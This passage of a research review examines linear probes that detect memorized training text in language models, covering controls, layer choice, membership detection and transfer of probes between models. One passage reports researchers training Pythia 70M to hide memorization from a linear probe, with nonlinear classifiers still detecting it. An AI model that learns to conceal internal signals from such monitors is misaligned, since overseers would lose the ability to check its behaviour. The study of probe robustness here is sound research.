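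Some of the passages may not be separate observations. In the earlier version, the researchers also ran the jackknife on Pythia 70M and Mistral-7B with a set made up entirely of licenses, which, judging by their names, included two GPL texts and two BSD texts. Testing a probe on one GPL text after training it on the other is close to the invented example with two copies of the MIT License. The mean gaps for this set were also much larger, at +0.583 and +0.699. Shared wording could have contributed to that, but so did a low null. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so a gap of +0.699 means the average null was about 0.30 or lower, far below chance.

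### Thirty passages from the Pile

Rupa and Andy addressed some of these problems by running the same procedure on a larger set, their 30 memorized passages from the Pile, with other Pile documents as controls. The gap peaked at +0.413, where the accuracy was 10.5 standard deviations above the null from shuffled labels. When they dropped one passage at a time, the peak gap stayed between +0.362 and +0.459.

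This is the strongest evidence in the study that a probe can recognize memorized passages it has not seen. With thirty passages, there are more than a billion ways to exchange labels within pairs, so the limit that applies to five or seven passages is irrelevant. The jackknife range is also much narrower than on GPT-2 Medium. The standard error is uncertain without the 30 individual values, but given such a narrow range it is probably around 0.1, which would put the gap of +0.413 clearly above zero.

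The +0.413 gap was measured at the best depth, so it should be compared with the peak gaps for the smaller sets, which range from +0.449 to +0.643, rather than with the mean gaps in the table. The 30 passages may also not be independent, because passages that models recite from the Pile are often licenses and website templates. If several share a template, the set contains fewer than 30 independent examples, and only a split by source would give a fair score.

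Unlike the earlier controls, the Pile controls are real documents that nobody altered for the experiment, so awkward paraphrasing can't explain this gap. The gap could still come from predictability, because the model predicts the memorized passages far better than these controls.

### The untrained model

Rupa and Andy ran their full procedure on an untrained Pythia 70M with the same seven passages. An untrained model has random weights, so it can't have memorized anything, and its gap should have been close to zero if the gap measured only memorization. The gap was +0.188, which is 58 percent of the trained model's +0.323.

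A probe can distinguish the licenses from their paraphrases even on an untrained model, because the final activation still contains information about which words came before. Each token gets its own random vector, and the random attention blocks mix the vectors of earlier tokens into the last one. If the licenses share words that the paraphrases replaced, the probe can learn to detect those words, much as a classifier trained only on the text would.

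The paraphrase null removes whatever separates one set of paraphrases from the other, but it doesn't remove differences between originals and paraphrases. The +0.188 that remains in the untrained gap must come from those differences or from chance variation among the seven passages.

The +0.135 difference between the two gaps can't simply be attributed to memorization. A trained model represents grammar, topic and style as well as individual words, which gives the probe more ways to tell an original from a paraphrase, even for a passage the model has never seen. But the untrained gap is largest in the first layer, at +0.327, and disappears by the last, while the trained gap peaks in the middle of the network, at +0.643. Random mixing of words alone therefore poorly explains the trained model's peak.

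The researchers ran this control only on Pythia 70M. The mean gap on trained GPT-2 Medium, +0.191, is almost the same as the gap on untrained Pythia 70M. The two models differ in size and architecture, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Finding out how much of GPT-2 Medium's gap comes from training would require running the control on an untrained GPT-2 Medium.

### Natural originals and awkward controls

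The control license begins, "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions." This is grammatical but odd, because people write licenses to grant permission, and the rest of the text has to fit the reversal. The activations of a model trained on ordinary English might reflect this oddness even if the model hasn't memorized the original.

The paraphrase null doesn't remove this effect. Imagine a probe that detects only awkward wording, with these invented accuracies:

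| Comparison | What the probe encounters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized passage against control | Natural text against awkward text | 0.95 |
| One paraphrase against another | Awkward text against awkward text | 0.50 |
| Gap | | +0.45 |

The gap is as large as the largest one on GPT-2 Medium, but the probe has detected no memorization. A null can cancel a difference only if it is equally present in both comparisons. Here both sets of paraphrases are awkward, so awkwardness affects the first accuracy but not the second.

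It is also unclear how the controls were made. The latest version of the paper describes paraphrases with replaced terms, while an earlier version describes the beginning of the memorized passage followed by randomly resampled text. Both versions report a mean gap of +0.191 for GPT-2 Medium, so perhaps only the description changed. Random continuations would be even less natural than a license that denies permission. The researchers have released the passages and controls, so others can check the wording.

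The test on 19 unmemorized legal passages is some evidence that awkwardness doesn't fully explain the probe's results. If the probe labeled any natural-sounding legal text as memorized, it should have flagged most of these passages, but at the depth with the largest gap it flagged few. However, the researchers synthesized the passages with fictional names, dates and addresses, and kept only those with an average log-probability below −2 per token. The probe may respond to such hard-to-predict text as it does to awkward text. The result therefore makes formal style an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the probe detects memorization, naturalness or predictability.

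GPT-2 Medium may also not have memorized all seven passages labeled as memorized. The Python code has the lowest average log-probability of the seven, −1.33, or a typical token probability of 26 percent, and the model might well fail an extraction test on it. The gap may therefore partly reflect a difference between well-known and invented text, even where the model can't recite the well-known text word for word.

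### Better controls

The simplest improvement is to replace the altered licenses with more fluent paraphrases. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) used paraphrases to test whether a model recognized sentences it had studied or only remembered their gist. Another language model, text-davinci-002, rewrote each sentence, changing "the undecided are usually mildly intrigued", for example, to "people who are undecided are usually mildly interested". Both versions are ordinary English and mean nearly the same thing, so a probe could no longer succeed by detecting a reversed meaning. It might still learn to detect machine-written prose, because the same model would write every control.

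Researchers can avoid that by choosing which of two paraphrases to include in the training data. *Hubble* (2025), which describes a suite of models for studying memorization, includes such a test. For each pair of paraphrases, the researchers inserted one into the training data and checked whether the model assigned it a higher likelihood than the other. A model that learned nothing from the insertion should assign the inserted version the higher likelihood about half the time.

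A probe study could borrow this design and choose which version to insert by coin flip. Original, rewritten and awkward sentences would then be about equally common in the inserted and uninserted groups. If a probe trained on some pairs could identify the inserted sentence in new pairs, differences in wording would not explain it. The inserted sentences would have to appear often enough for the model to recite them, because a slight preference for one paraphrase is not word-for-word memorization. Keeping only the sentences that the model can recite would bring back some differences in wording, because predictable sentences are easier to recite. It would be safer to choose the number of copies in advance and keep every pair.

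Researchers could use fewer resources by testing a probe on an existing model. The word-repetition experiment from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* compared Wikipedia articles from the model's training data with newer ones, so both groups were natural text from one source. For a probe study, researchers would first have to find older articles that the model can recite, since most articles in the training data are not memorized. Newer articles also mention recent events and dates, so researchers should check whether a classifier given only the text can tell the two groups apart.

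Researchers could eliminate differences between texts by testing the same passages in two models, one trained on the passages and the other trained on the same data without them or any near copies. They could then run the leave-one-out procedure on both models and compare the gaps. Unlike an untrained Pythia, the second model would have learned enough English to detect awkward wording in a license, so it would show how well a probe can do using wording and style alone. Obscure passages that researchers insert would suit this test better than famous licenses because they are much easier to leave out of the training data.

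## Which layers, activations and token positions work best?

In studies of recitation, the best layer for a memorization probe ranges from a third of the way through the model to the end. Much of this variation comes from differences in the passages and labels used, so the best layer in one study may not be the best in another.

Models have different numbers of layers, so depth is easier to compare as the fraction of layers that have already run. Pythia 1B has 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15, so the output of layer 3 is at a depth of 4/16, or 0.25.

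### Layer curves for recitation

Slonski's residual stream probes reached very high validation accuracy by layer 3 and approached 100 percent in later layers. His tests on speeches suggest that a reliable signal appears later than layer 3. The table shows the probe's average output, from 0 (novel) to 100 (memorized), for speeches with no text before them.

| Layer | Depth | Memorized speeches | Novel speeches | Difference |
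|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 64.2 | 53.9 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 79.9 | 32.3 | 47.6 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 82.6 | 14.3 | 68.3 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 99.6 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 98.6 | 0.0 | 98.6 |

Novel speeches still average 32.3 at layer 3, and the two groups don't fully separate until layer 9. The validation set was easier because the probe could identify much of its novel text by genre. Genre still strongly affects scores at layer 3, where mentioning the Bible before a novel speech doubles its score to 65.7. The speech test also covers only the first 20 usable tokens, when the model has little evidence of which text it is processing. Slonski notes that some memorized passages produce a strong signal from the first layer and others only after several layers.

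Rupa and Andy's leave-one-out probes, which read the final token of a passage, give a more gradual curve on Pythia 70M. These are the results for eight passages:

| Layers completed | Accuracy | Paraphrase null | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 0.563 | 0.500 | +0.063 |
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.533 | +0.116 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.568 | +0.307 |
| 3 | 0.794 | 0.503 | +0.291 |
| 4 | 0.924 | 0.494 | +0.430 |
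| 5 | 0.891 | 0.488 | +0.403 |
| 6 | 0.992 | 0.455 | +0.537 |

Most of the gap is present after two of the six layers. The dips at depths 3 and 5 mean little, because both are smaller than the eighth of the score that each passage and its control contribute. In the test with matched vocabulary, accuracy was 59 percent after one layer and stayed between 64 and 73 percent from the second layer on.

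The location of the peak varies widely:

| Model | Passages | Layers completed at the peak | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 8 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Pythia 70M | 7 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Pythia 70M | 30 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| Pythia 160M | 7 | 11 of 12 | 0.92 |
| Pythia 410M | 7 | 9 of 24 | 0.38 |
| Pythia 1B | 7 | 11 of 16 | 0.69 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7 | 21 of 24 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 11 of 32 | 0.34 |

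With seven passages, the peak is at different depths in different Pythia models, but it doesn't move steadily toward earlier or later layers as the models grow. Removing one short Python header from the set of eight passages moves the peak almost as much within Pythia 70M. The gap falls from +0.537 to +0.241 at depth 6 and rises from +0.430 to +0.643 at depth 4. A peak that depends this much on one passage can't show where a model processes memorized text, or whether that location changes with model size.

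On Pythia 1B, the leave-one-out peak is at the output of layer 10, the same layer in which Slonski found his best neurons. This match is a useful hint for building a probe on that model, but it could easily be a coincidence because the model has only 16 layers and the peak is so unstable.

### Early layers reveal the words, late layers the prediction

In its early layers, a model has done little more than look up each token and mix in some context, so a probe there mostly detects wording. If memorized and novel texts differ in vocabulary, the probe can score well without detecting recall. This is why Rupa and Andy's embedding-layer probe on GPT-2 Medium flagged nearly all of the unmemorized legal passages, and why the gap on the untrained model was largest after the first layer.

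The last layers compute the prediction of the next token. Slonski found that the number of residual stream coordinates that separate repeated text from other text rises sharply at layer 11, which he describes as a transition from enriching the context to predicting the next token. A probe on late layers can therefore detect recall more easily, but it can also detect confidence or the identity of the next token.

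Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, largely removed differences in wording. They labeled examples by how the model behaved on artificial tasks, not by whether it recited a passage. In one task, the training data always paired a name with the same color, such as "Vicky" with red, while clues in the prompt implied a different color, such as crimson. Answering "red" counted as memorizing and "crimson" as generalizing. In another, the model added four numbers, but certain pairs in the last two positions had always led to a meaningless code instead of the sum.

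The researchers then looked for pairs of nearly identical prompts that produced different behaviors. They shuffled the clues or swapped the first two numbers, neither of which changes the correct answer. They recorded the hidden states after the whole prompt and trained a separate classifier on each layer. The early layers showed little difference between the behaviors, and classification improved substantially in deeper layers, both in GPT-2 models trained from scratch and in a fine-tuned Llama 3.2.

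This is expected when the words are the same and only the answers differ. However, a late-layer classifier for the addition task could succeed by detecting whether the next token will be a code or a digit. The study supports using deeper layers to predict which answer a model will give, but it doesn't locate a general memorization signal.

### A layer-10 neuron as the source of the labels

Slonski's layer curve is also harder to interpret because his large-scale labels come from neuron 1857 in layer 10. Before its nonlinear function is applied, that neuron is itself a linear probe on the residual stream entering the layer, apart from a rescaling step.

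Before an MLP reads the stream vector x, a step called layer normalization subtracts the mean of its coordinates, m, and divides by their standard deviation, s. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number γᵢ and adds another, βᵢ. If the neuron has weights uᵢ and bias c, its value before the nonlinear function is

a = Σ uᵢ(γᵢ(xᵢ − m)/s + βᵢ) + c

Collecting the fixed numbers gives

a = (v·x)/s + k

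where vᵢ is uᵢγᵢ minus the average of all the uᵢγᵢ, and k = c + Σuᵢβᵢ. If values below t count as memorized, as they do for neuron 6181 with t = −1.3, the rule a < t becomes

v·x < (t − k)s

A linear probe on the stream compares v·x with a fixed number, while the neuron's cut-off depends on s, which can vary from token to token. If k is 0 and t is −1.3, the cut-off for v·x is −13 when s is 10 and −14.3 when s is 11, so the two rules disagree only about tokens near the boundary. The rescaling may also carry some information about confidence, because coordinate 1668, which tracks the model's certainty, has unusually large values that affect s.

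The layer curve is thus best read as showing how well a probe at each depth predicts neuron 1857. At the input to layer 10, high accuracy is nearly guaranteed. High accuracy at layer 3 means the neuron's value is already predictable there, at least in the clear stretches that the ten-token rule keeps. Accuracy should stay high in later layers because the residual stream usually retains the information the neuron used. A neuron that detected only scripture could produce a similar curve.

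To find out at which layer recitation becomes detectable, researchers need labels that don't come from any layer, such as the results of extraction tests. Slonski's 10,000 hand-labeled tokens come closer to this. The best single neuron in layer 10 reached 99 percent on those tokens, which is better evidence for the middle and later layers than the trained probes' curve.

### MLP neurons and the residual stream

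Slonski suggests three reasons MLP neurons separated his two groups better than other activations did: MLPs are good at extracting features, earlier research identified them as a main store of facts, and their hidden activations don't have to be added directly to the residual stream, which gives each neuron more freedom to specialize.

But his comparison ranks single activations. A probe combines many, so it can easily detect a signal that is spread thinly across the whole stream. The neurons get all their information from the stream, so they can't contain more of the signal than the stream does, but they can concentrate it in one place. This makes MLP neurons a good choice for a single-neuron detector, but it doesn't show that a probe on them will be more accurate.

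Whether a probe is linear also depends on which activations it uses. Each MLP neuron's activation, taken after the nonlinear function, is a weighted sum of the normalized residual stream passed through that function. A linear probe on these activations is therefore a two-layer probe on the stream, with a hidden layer that was already trained as part of the language model.

Probes can also use attention heads, but the heads that carry out a process may not be the best ones for detecting it. In Slonski's study of repetition, the heads that located earlier copies of a token were often not the ones that best distinguished repeated text from other text. He attributes this to the more discriminating heads retaining more of the context.

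### Layers and neurons for detecting membership

More researchers have published layer results for membership than for recitation. But the non-members in membership tests are often newer than the members, so a probe can separate the two using names and events that indicate a text's date.

#### Averages over all tokens

*LUMIA* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2024) averaged the activations over all the tokens in a text and trained a separate classifier on each layer to distinguish members (texts in the training data) from non-members. Most datasets had 1,000 of each. On Pythia models, layers 4 and 5 worked best when members and non-members came from different periods, while layers 15 and 16 worked best on the Mimir datasets, which limit how many word sequences a non-member can share with members. On GPT-Neo, deep layers around layer 25 always worked best.

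Layer numbers averaged over models of different sizes are hard to interpret. Pythia 160M has 12 layers and Pythia 12B has 36, so layer 5 is about 40 percent of the way through the smaller model but only about 14 percent of the way through the larger one, and layer 15 exists only in the larger one.

The early peak on the date-split datasets is consistent with the idea that those probes can use wording. On WikiMIA, which compares older and newer Wikipedia text, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.99, but a text-only method reached 0.987. On arXiv papers a month apart, the best probe reached 0.93 and a text-only method reached 0.684. The activations seem to add information there, though a better text classifier might close part of the gap.

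Mimir is harder, with an AUC for Pythia 12B of only 0.58 on both PubMed and Hacker News text at the loosest overlap limit. Stricter limits produced higher AUCs, but they also select non-members with more unusual wording, so a high score could come from how the texts were selected, even without a date difference.

#### The final token after a question

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, had a better way of keeping dates out of the training labels. They collected texts that the model had not seen and fine-tuned a copy of the model on a random half of them. They then trained a logistic regression probe on the copy's activations to tell the two halves apart, and applied it to the original model. Because the split was random, date and topic couldn't reliably predict the training labels.

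The test texts still differed in date, since the non-members in the researchers' own benchmark were arXiv abstracts from 2024 onward. The probe's AUC was between 0.57 and 0.60 on that benchmark and between 0.66 and 0.70 on WikiMIA. The researchers chose the layer on a validation set but did not report which layers they chose or how the probe's performance varied by layer.

The difference on WikiMIA between this probe's 0.70 and the 0.99 reported by Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues is poor evidence that averaging over tokens works better. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues used training members and non-members from different periods, so their classifier could learn to recognize dates. The two studies also used different training methods.

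#### Counting active neurons

Tang, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs*, used MLP neurons instead of the stream. Their method, NA-PDD, works as follows:

1. Treat a neuron as active if its output is above 1.
2. Run 100 members and 100 non-members through the model, and count how often each neuron is active in each group.
3. Call it a member neuron if it is active more than 1.5 times as often for members, and a non-member neuron in the reverse case.
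4. Select the ten layers in which member neurons most outnumber non-member neurons.
5. For a new text, calculate what share of each type is active in those layers, and divide the member share by the non-member share.

The researchers took all their news articles from August 2017 to avoid date differences, and altered some of them to make non-members. The table compares the method's AUC, in percent, with that of a final-token probe based on Liu, Zhu and colleagues' approach.

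| Non-members | Model | Active neurons | Final-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer arXiv abstracts | OpenLLaMA 13B | 59.3 | 59.0 |
| Newer Wikipedia text | Pythia 2.8B | 75.8 | 69.8 |
| News translated into French and back | Pythia 2.8B | 92.4 | 65.3 |
| News with 15% of tokens masked and refilled | Pythia 2.8B | 98.8 | 81.3 |
| News rewritten by a language model | Pythia 2.8B | 99.6 | 90.7 |

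MLP neurons have a large advantage over the residual stream only when the non-members are machine-altered. In those three cases, the members are original articles, so neurons that respond to machine-written or slightly garbled prose would separate the groups without detecting membership. Matching the dates removed the difference in age between the groups but introduced this difference in style. The results are therefore weak evidence that MLP neurons are better than the residual stream for detecting membership, and even weaker evidence that they are better for detecting recitation.

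### One token or an average over tokens

For recitation, averaging is useful when the whole text is memorized. With a linear probe, averaging the activations first gives the same result as averaging the weighted sums afterward:

w·(average of hₜ) + b = average of (w·hₜ + b)

Suppose recitation raises a token's weighted sum by 2, and the sums otherwise have a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over 100 independent tokens reduces the standard deviation to 0.1. If all 100 tokens are recited, the average rises by 2, which is 20 standard deviations, compared with 2 for a single token. But if only seven are recited, as in a news article that quotes "We hold these truths to be self-evident", the average rises by 0.14, or 1.4 standard deviations. A token-level probe is better for finding such a quotation and also shows where it is.

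Errors on neighboring tokens are correlated, so averaging usually helps less than this, and it doesn't reduce errors that all the tokens share.

A single final token avoids dilution but may carry little information about the text before it. For example, an abstract normally ends with a period, where the model's main task is to predict what follows. Liu, Zhu and colleagues got better results by adding a question such as "Is the above statement correct? Answer:" and reading the activations after it. On TinyLLaMA, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the average AUC was 0.579 with such questions and 0.543 without them. The question prompts the model to combine information about the whole text at one position. This method is less suitable for detecting recitation token by token, because the model is then predicting an answer instead of continuing the passage.

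Rupa and Andy provide some evidence that activations differ between memorized and control passages at many token positions. They trained Pythia 70M to hide the difference from a linear probe on the final token, but a new linear probe on activations averaged over all positions still scored between 0.914 and 0.955 at depths 3 to 5. Because the model had been altered, the result doesn't show which position works best in an ordinary one.

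A probe that predicts recitation before the model starts answering can only use activations from the prompt. *ISACL* (2025) averages the last layer's activations over the prompt to predict whether the model will leak copyrighted text. That average can help decide whether to block an answer, but it can't identify which words of the answer would be copied.

### Linear or two-layer probes

There is little evidence that memorization probes need a hidden layer. Slonski's linear and two-layer probes both reached 99.9 percent, but the labels came from a single neuron, which made the task almost linear. A fair comparison would label passages by hand or with extraction tests, then evaluate both probes on passages left out of their training. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues call their classifiers linear probes but implement them as multilayer perceptrons, so their results don't show how well a single weighted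 sum performs.

Nonlinear classifiers detected memorized text more accurately than linear ones after Rupa and Andy trained Pythia 70M to hide the difference in the average over positions as well. They report accuracy with the predictions reversed whenever that helps, so even an uninformative probe tends to score above 0.5. At depths 3 to 5, the linear probe's accuracy fell to between 0.548 and 0.568, while the strongest nonlinear classifier still reached between 0.702 and 0.789. The two multilayer perceptrons lost accuracy along with the linear probes, and the strongest classifier was of another type.

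For an ordinary model, a linear probe is the better starting point because it is less likely to overfit to a few passages. A two-layer probe is worth using if it does better on passages it wasn't trained on, even when the novel text matches the memorized text in genre and predictability.

### Choosing a layer without inflating the score

Reporting the best of many layers inflates the score, and for an AUC the size of the effect is easy to estimate. With m members and n non-members, the standard error when there is no difference to find is

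√((m + n + 1)/(12mn))

With 200 texts in each group, the standard error of a chance-level AUC is about 0.029. If 36 layers gave independent results, the highest AUC would average about 0.56 by chance alone. Neighboring layers give similar results, so picking the best layer inflates the AUC by less than this, but the inflation still matters for AUCs near 0.58. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues split most of their datasets into 1,600 training texts and 400 held-out texts and reported the layer with the highest AUC. They averaged three repetitions, which reduces the noise, but they describe no separate set for choosing the layer.

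The problem is worse with few passages. Rupa and Andy shuffled their labels 200 times and recorded the best accuracy over depths 2 to 6 of Pythia 70M, again reversing the predictions when that raised accuracy. The 95th percentile was 0.929, so a best-layer accuracy of 0.9 in this test would not have been strong evidence that the probe detected memorization.

A sound way to choose a layer is to split the passages by source into training, validation and test sets. The researcher trains a probe on each layer's activations, picks the probe with the best validation result, and measures only that probe's accuracy on the test set.

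With only 30 passages, nested leave-one-out testing is better than setting aside two groups, which wastes data. The researcher holds out one passage and its control, runs a leave-one-out test on the other 29 pairs to choose a layer, and then tests the probe on the held-out pair at that layer. Repeating this for every passage takes about 5,200 small logistic regressions on a six-layer model, which require little compute. The final score then includes the drop in performance from sometimes choosing the wrong layer.

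The researcher should also publish the whole layer curve, with the null at each layer and a range calculated by resampling passages. If the choice of layer varies widely with the passages used, combining several layers may be safer. Tang and colleagues found that the exact number of layers made little difference to their neuron method on Pythia 2.8B. On the translated news articles, the method's AUC was 89.6 percent with one layer, 91.2 percent with five, and at least 90.2 percent with any larger number up to all 32.

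## Do probes work on other kinds of text and in other models?

A probe that recognizes a software license it wasn't trained on may still fail on song lyrics, and its weights may be useless in a different language model. When researchers claim that a memorization probe generalizes, they could mean any of three things:

- The same probe works on new kinds of text. A researcher trains a probe on Pythia 1B with licenses, then uses it on lyrics in the same model.
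- The same recipe works on another model. The researcher repeats the whole procedure on Mistral-7B, with new labels and new probe weights.
- The same weights work in another model. The researcher applies the weights learned on Pythia 1B to Mistral-7B's activations without retraining.

Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. Rupa and Andy found a positive memorization gap on Pythia, GPT-2 and Mistral models, but they trained new probes for each model, so their result supports only the claim that the training recipe works across models.

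### New kinds of text

Patel and Wang (2024), in *Preventing Memorized Completions Through White-Box Filtering*, trained probes to detect when a language model reproduces memorized training data. They compared the probes with text classifiers, which use only the words. According to the abstract, the probes generalized better in many tests and needed fewer training examples and parameters. The abstract gives no accuracies and doesn't name the models or the kinds of text, so it is unclear how different the test texts were from the training texts.

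A text classifier trained on licenses learns words such as "hereby", which don't help it recognize memorized lyrics. The model's activations could contain a sign that memorized licenses and lyrics share. But that sign could be the model's confidence, which a text classifier can't observe, so a probe that detected only confidence might also beat text classifiers on new kinds of text.

Patel and Wang used their probes in a rejection-sampling filter, which discards any completion the probe flags and generates another. (*ISACL*, by contrast, predicts leaks from the prompt alone.) A false alarm only means another attempt. A miss is more serious, because the probe always gives the same completion of the same prompt the same score, so resampling won't catch a memorized song that the probe misses. The filter therefore depends heavily on the probe's recall for the kinds of text that users ask for.

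Slonski's results show that one probe can cover several kinds of text, but not that it would work on a kind left out of training. He reported the probe's accuracy by data source and took the results as evidence that it works across different kinds of text. The probe was accurate on books, speeches, licenses and disclaimers, but the memorized examples he trained it on came from those same sources.

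#### Quotations and literary openings

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a memorization signal carries over from one kind of text to another. They collected famous quotations and famous opening lines of books, plays and poems, and had GPT-4 write invented counterparts for each group. They then found one direction in the model's activations that separated famous from invented quotations, and another that separated famous from invented openings. They report that each direction was highly accurate on held-out examples from its own group and also worked well on the other group, but they give no figures for either result.

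The transfer makes it less likely that the probe relies on something specific to one group, such as the typical length or subject of a quotation. It can't rule out a difference between the famous and novel texts that appears in both groups. GPT-4 wrote all the novel text, so a direction that detected GPT-4's prose could transfer just as well, and so could one that detected confidence. Zou and colleagues also treated the famous texts as probably memorized without reporting an extraction test for each one.

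They obtained more reliable numbers by using the directions to change the model's output. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the beginnings of just over 100 well-known quotations that they had not used to find the directions. With its activations unchanged, the model completed 89.3 percent of the quotations exactly. They then repeated the test while subtracting each direction from the activations, adding it, or using a version with shuffled coordinates.

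| Source of the direction | Shuffled | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 85.4% | 81.6% | 47.6% |
| Literary openings | 87.4% | 84.5% | 37.9% |

Subtracting the direction found using literary openings reduced exact completions of quotations more than subtracting the direction found using quotations. The difference was about ten quotations and may be chance, but the openings direction clearly affects quotations too. The model's accuracy on the years of historical events fell only from 97.2 to 96.2 percent, so the subtraction did not simply damage its recall of facts.

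#### Contaminated math benchmarks

Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DICE*, built a detector for a related problem. Fine-tuning a model on questions that resemble a benchmark's can raise its score on that benchmark without improving its general math ability as much. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on general instructions to make a clean model. To make a contaminated model, they added half of the test questions from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, to the training data.

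They ran the same questions through both models and trained a small neural network to tell, from the activations at the final token, which model was processing the question. They used the layer where the two models' activations differed most, which was a late layer.

The detector had an AUC of at least 0.999 on three sets of questions it hadn't trained on: the other half of the GSM8K test set, paraphrases of the first half, and a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. Min-k, a method based on a text's least probable tokens, had an AUC of only 0.568 on the other half.

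A positive label here means that the model saw similar questions during fine-tuning, not that it can recite the question itself. The contaminated model was fine-tuned on half of the test set, but questions from the other half also count as positives. In a preliminary experiment, LLaMA2-7B was fine-tuned on five copies of each question in one half. It then answered 94.1 percent of those questions correctly, but only 15.7 percent of those in the other half. A detector that does almost perfectly on both halves is probably identifying the fine-tuned model rather than the individual questions that model memorized.

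The design has an advantage over most memorization studies because both classes contain exactly the same questions, so genre and wording can't separate them. But the three test sets are all closely related to the training questions. Tu and colleagues label both models negative on benchmarks that differ more, such as MATH, so those benchmarks can't show whether the detector finds contamination in a new kind of text.

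#### Thresholds on new text

Even a probe that ranks new texts well may need a new threshold. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests using XSTest, a set of prompts in which alarming words occur in both safe and unsafe requests. On held-out types of XSTest prompts, the AUC was 0.88 to 0.93 across four models. On OR-Bench, whose prompts other researchers wrote in a different way, it fell to 0.67 to 0.84. A threshold that caught 90 percent of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19 to 34 percent of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

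A memorization probe could have the same problem. If lyrics generally score lower than licenses, a threshold set on licenses might miss most recited lyrics, even if the probe scores them higher than novel lyrics. A small set of labeled lyrics would be enough to check for this.

### Refitting the recipe on another model

A method for training probes is more likely to work on a new model if that model processes recited text much as the original model does. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* looked for these similarities in 20 models from six families, including Pythia, three generations of OLMo, and the StarCoder code models. The researchers sampled up to 300,000 training sequences from each kind of text and gave each model 32 tokens to continue.

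In all six families, the probability of the correct token rises slowly through the early layers and sharply in the later ones, and it is much higher for memorized tokens than for others. Later layers are therefore a reasonable place to start when refitting a probe. But the model's confidence also separates memorized tokens from the rest in every family, so a recipe that works in all six could be detecting confidence rather than memorization.

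#### Attention heads for different kinds of text

The researchers also tested which attention heads matter for recitation. They replaced one head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measured how much the model's recitation of a memorized sequence changed. They then compared the most important 20 percent of heads across sequences.

The reported overlap, J, is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. Each set therefore shares a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of its heads with the other. For Pythia 12B, the average J between two kinds of text was 0.15, which means that about 26 percent of the important heads were the same, compared with 20 percent for two random sets.

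| Model | Heads shared within one kind of text | Heads shared between two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 73% | 63% |
| Pythia 12B | 81% | 26% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 98% | 37% |
| StarCoder 7B | 98% | 24% |

In the larger models, different kinds of text mostly depend on different heads. A probe that reads attention heads and was trained only on licenses might therefore miss recited code. The risk is smaller for a probe on the residual stream, because every head writes to the stream. But a linear probe trained on licenses could still miss code if the heads for code and licenses write in different directions. Pythia 1B uses many of the same heads for different kinds of text, so high accuracy on several kinds in that model is weak evidence that a probe refitted on a much larger model would do equally well.

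A few heads (1.4 percent of those in OLMo 3 32B) mattered for nearly every kind of text. The researchers suggest that these heads are important for memorization itself. But they made these comparisons only on memorized sequences, so some of the heads may be needed to continue any text.

Each model family also has a characteristic distribution of important heads across its layers. The similarity between models' layer profiles averaged about 0.9 within the Pythia family and was lower between families. A researcher who moves from Pythia to OLMo should therefore choose the layer again. A good layer is easier to guess within one family, but it still needs to be checked, because the best depth varied widely in Rupa and Andy's Pythia results.

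#### Different models recite different amounts and kinds of text

The share of sampled training sequences that a model could reproduce from memory differed by a factor of up to 100 between model families, and was nearly 10 percent for StarCoder. A probe's precision depends on how common memorized text is, so a probe refitted on another model can have the same accuracy but different precision.

Models also differ in the kinds of text they memorize. About 74 percent of the memorized sequences in Pythia 12B were highly structured text such as code, and 9 percent were ordinary prose. In OLMo 3 32B, 44 percent were highly structured text and 48 percent were prose. If a researcher trains each probe on a random sample of its model's memorized sequences, the Pythia probe will train mainly on structured text and the OLMo probe will train on much more prose. Any difference in their accuracy could then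 come from the text instead of the model.

### Why probe weights cannot simply be copied

A linear probe for Pythia 1B's residual stream can't be applied to Mistral-7B's, because the probe has 2,048 weights, one for each coordinate, and Mistral-7B's stream has 4,096 coordinates.

A probe trained on one model can't be expected to work on another, even if the two are the same size. GPT-2 Medium and Pythia 410M both have 24 layers and 1,024 coordinates, but they started from different random weights and were trained on different data, so coordinate 500 in one has no particular relation to coordinate 500 in the other. In a toy case with two coordinates, recitation might raise only the first coordinate in one model and only the second in the other. A probe with weights (1, 0) would then detect recitation in the first model but miss it in the second.

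In a space with 1,024 coordinates, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.03 (1/√1024), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A copied probe would therefore usually score close to chance.

Reusing a probe in another model is more plausible if that model was made by training the original further, or if researchers learn how the two models' activations correspond and convert the probe's weights to match.

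### Converting a probe with a linear map

To convert a probe from model A to model B, researchers run the same ordinary texts through both models. They then fit a matrix M and an offset c that predict A's activations from B's:

h_A ≈ M h_B + c

Substituting this into the probe's weighted sum gives

w·h_A + b ≈ (Mᵀw)·h_B + (w·c + b)

The converted probe therefore has weights Mᵀw and bias w·c + b. For example, suppose A has two coordinates and B has three. If the rows of M are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1), and the original weights are (0.5, −1), the converted weights are (0.5, −1, 2), one for each coordinate of B. Fitting the map requires no labels.

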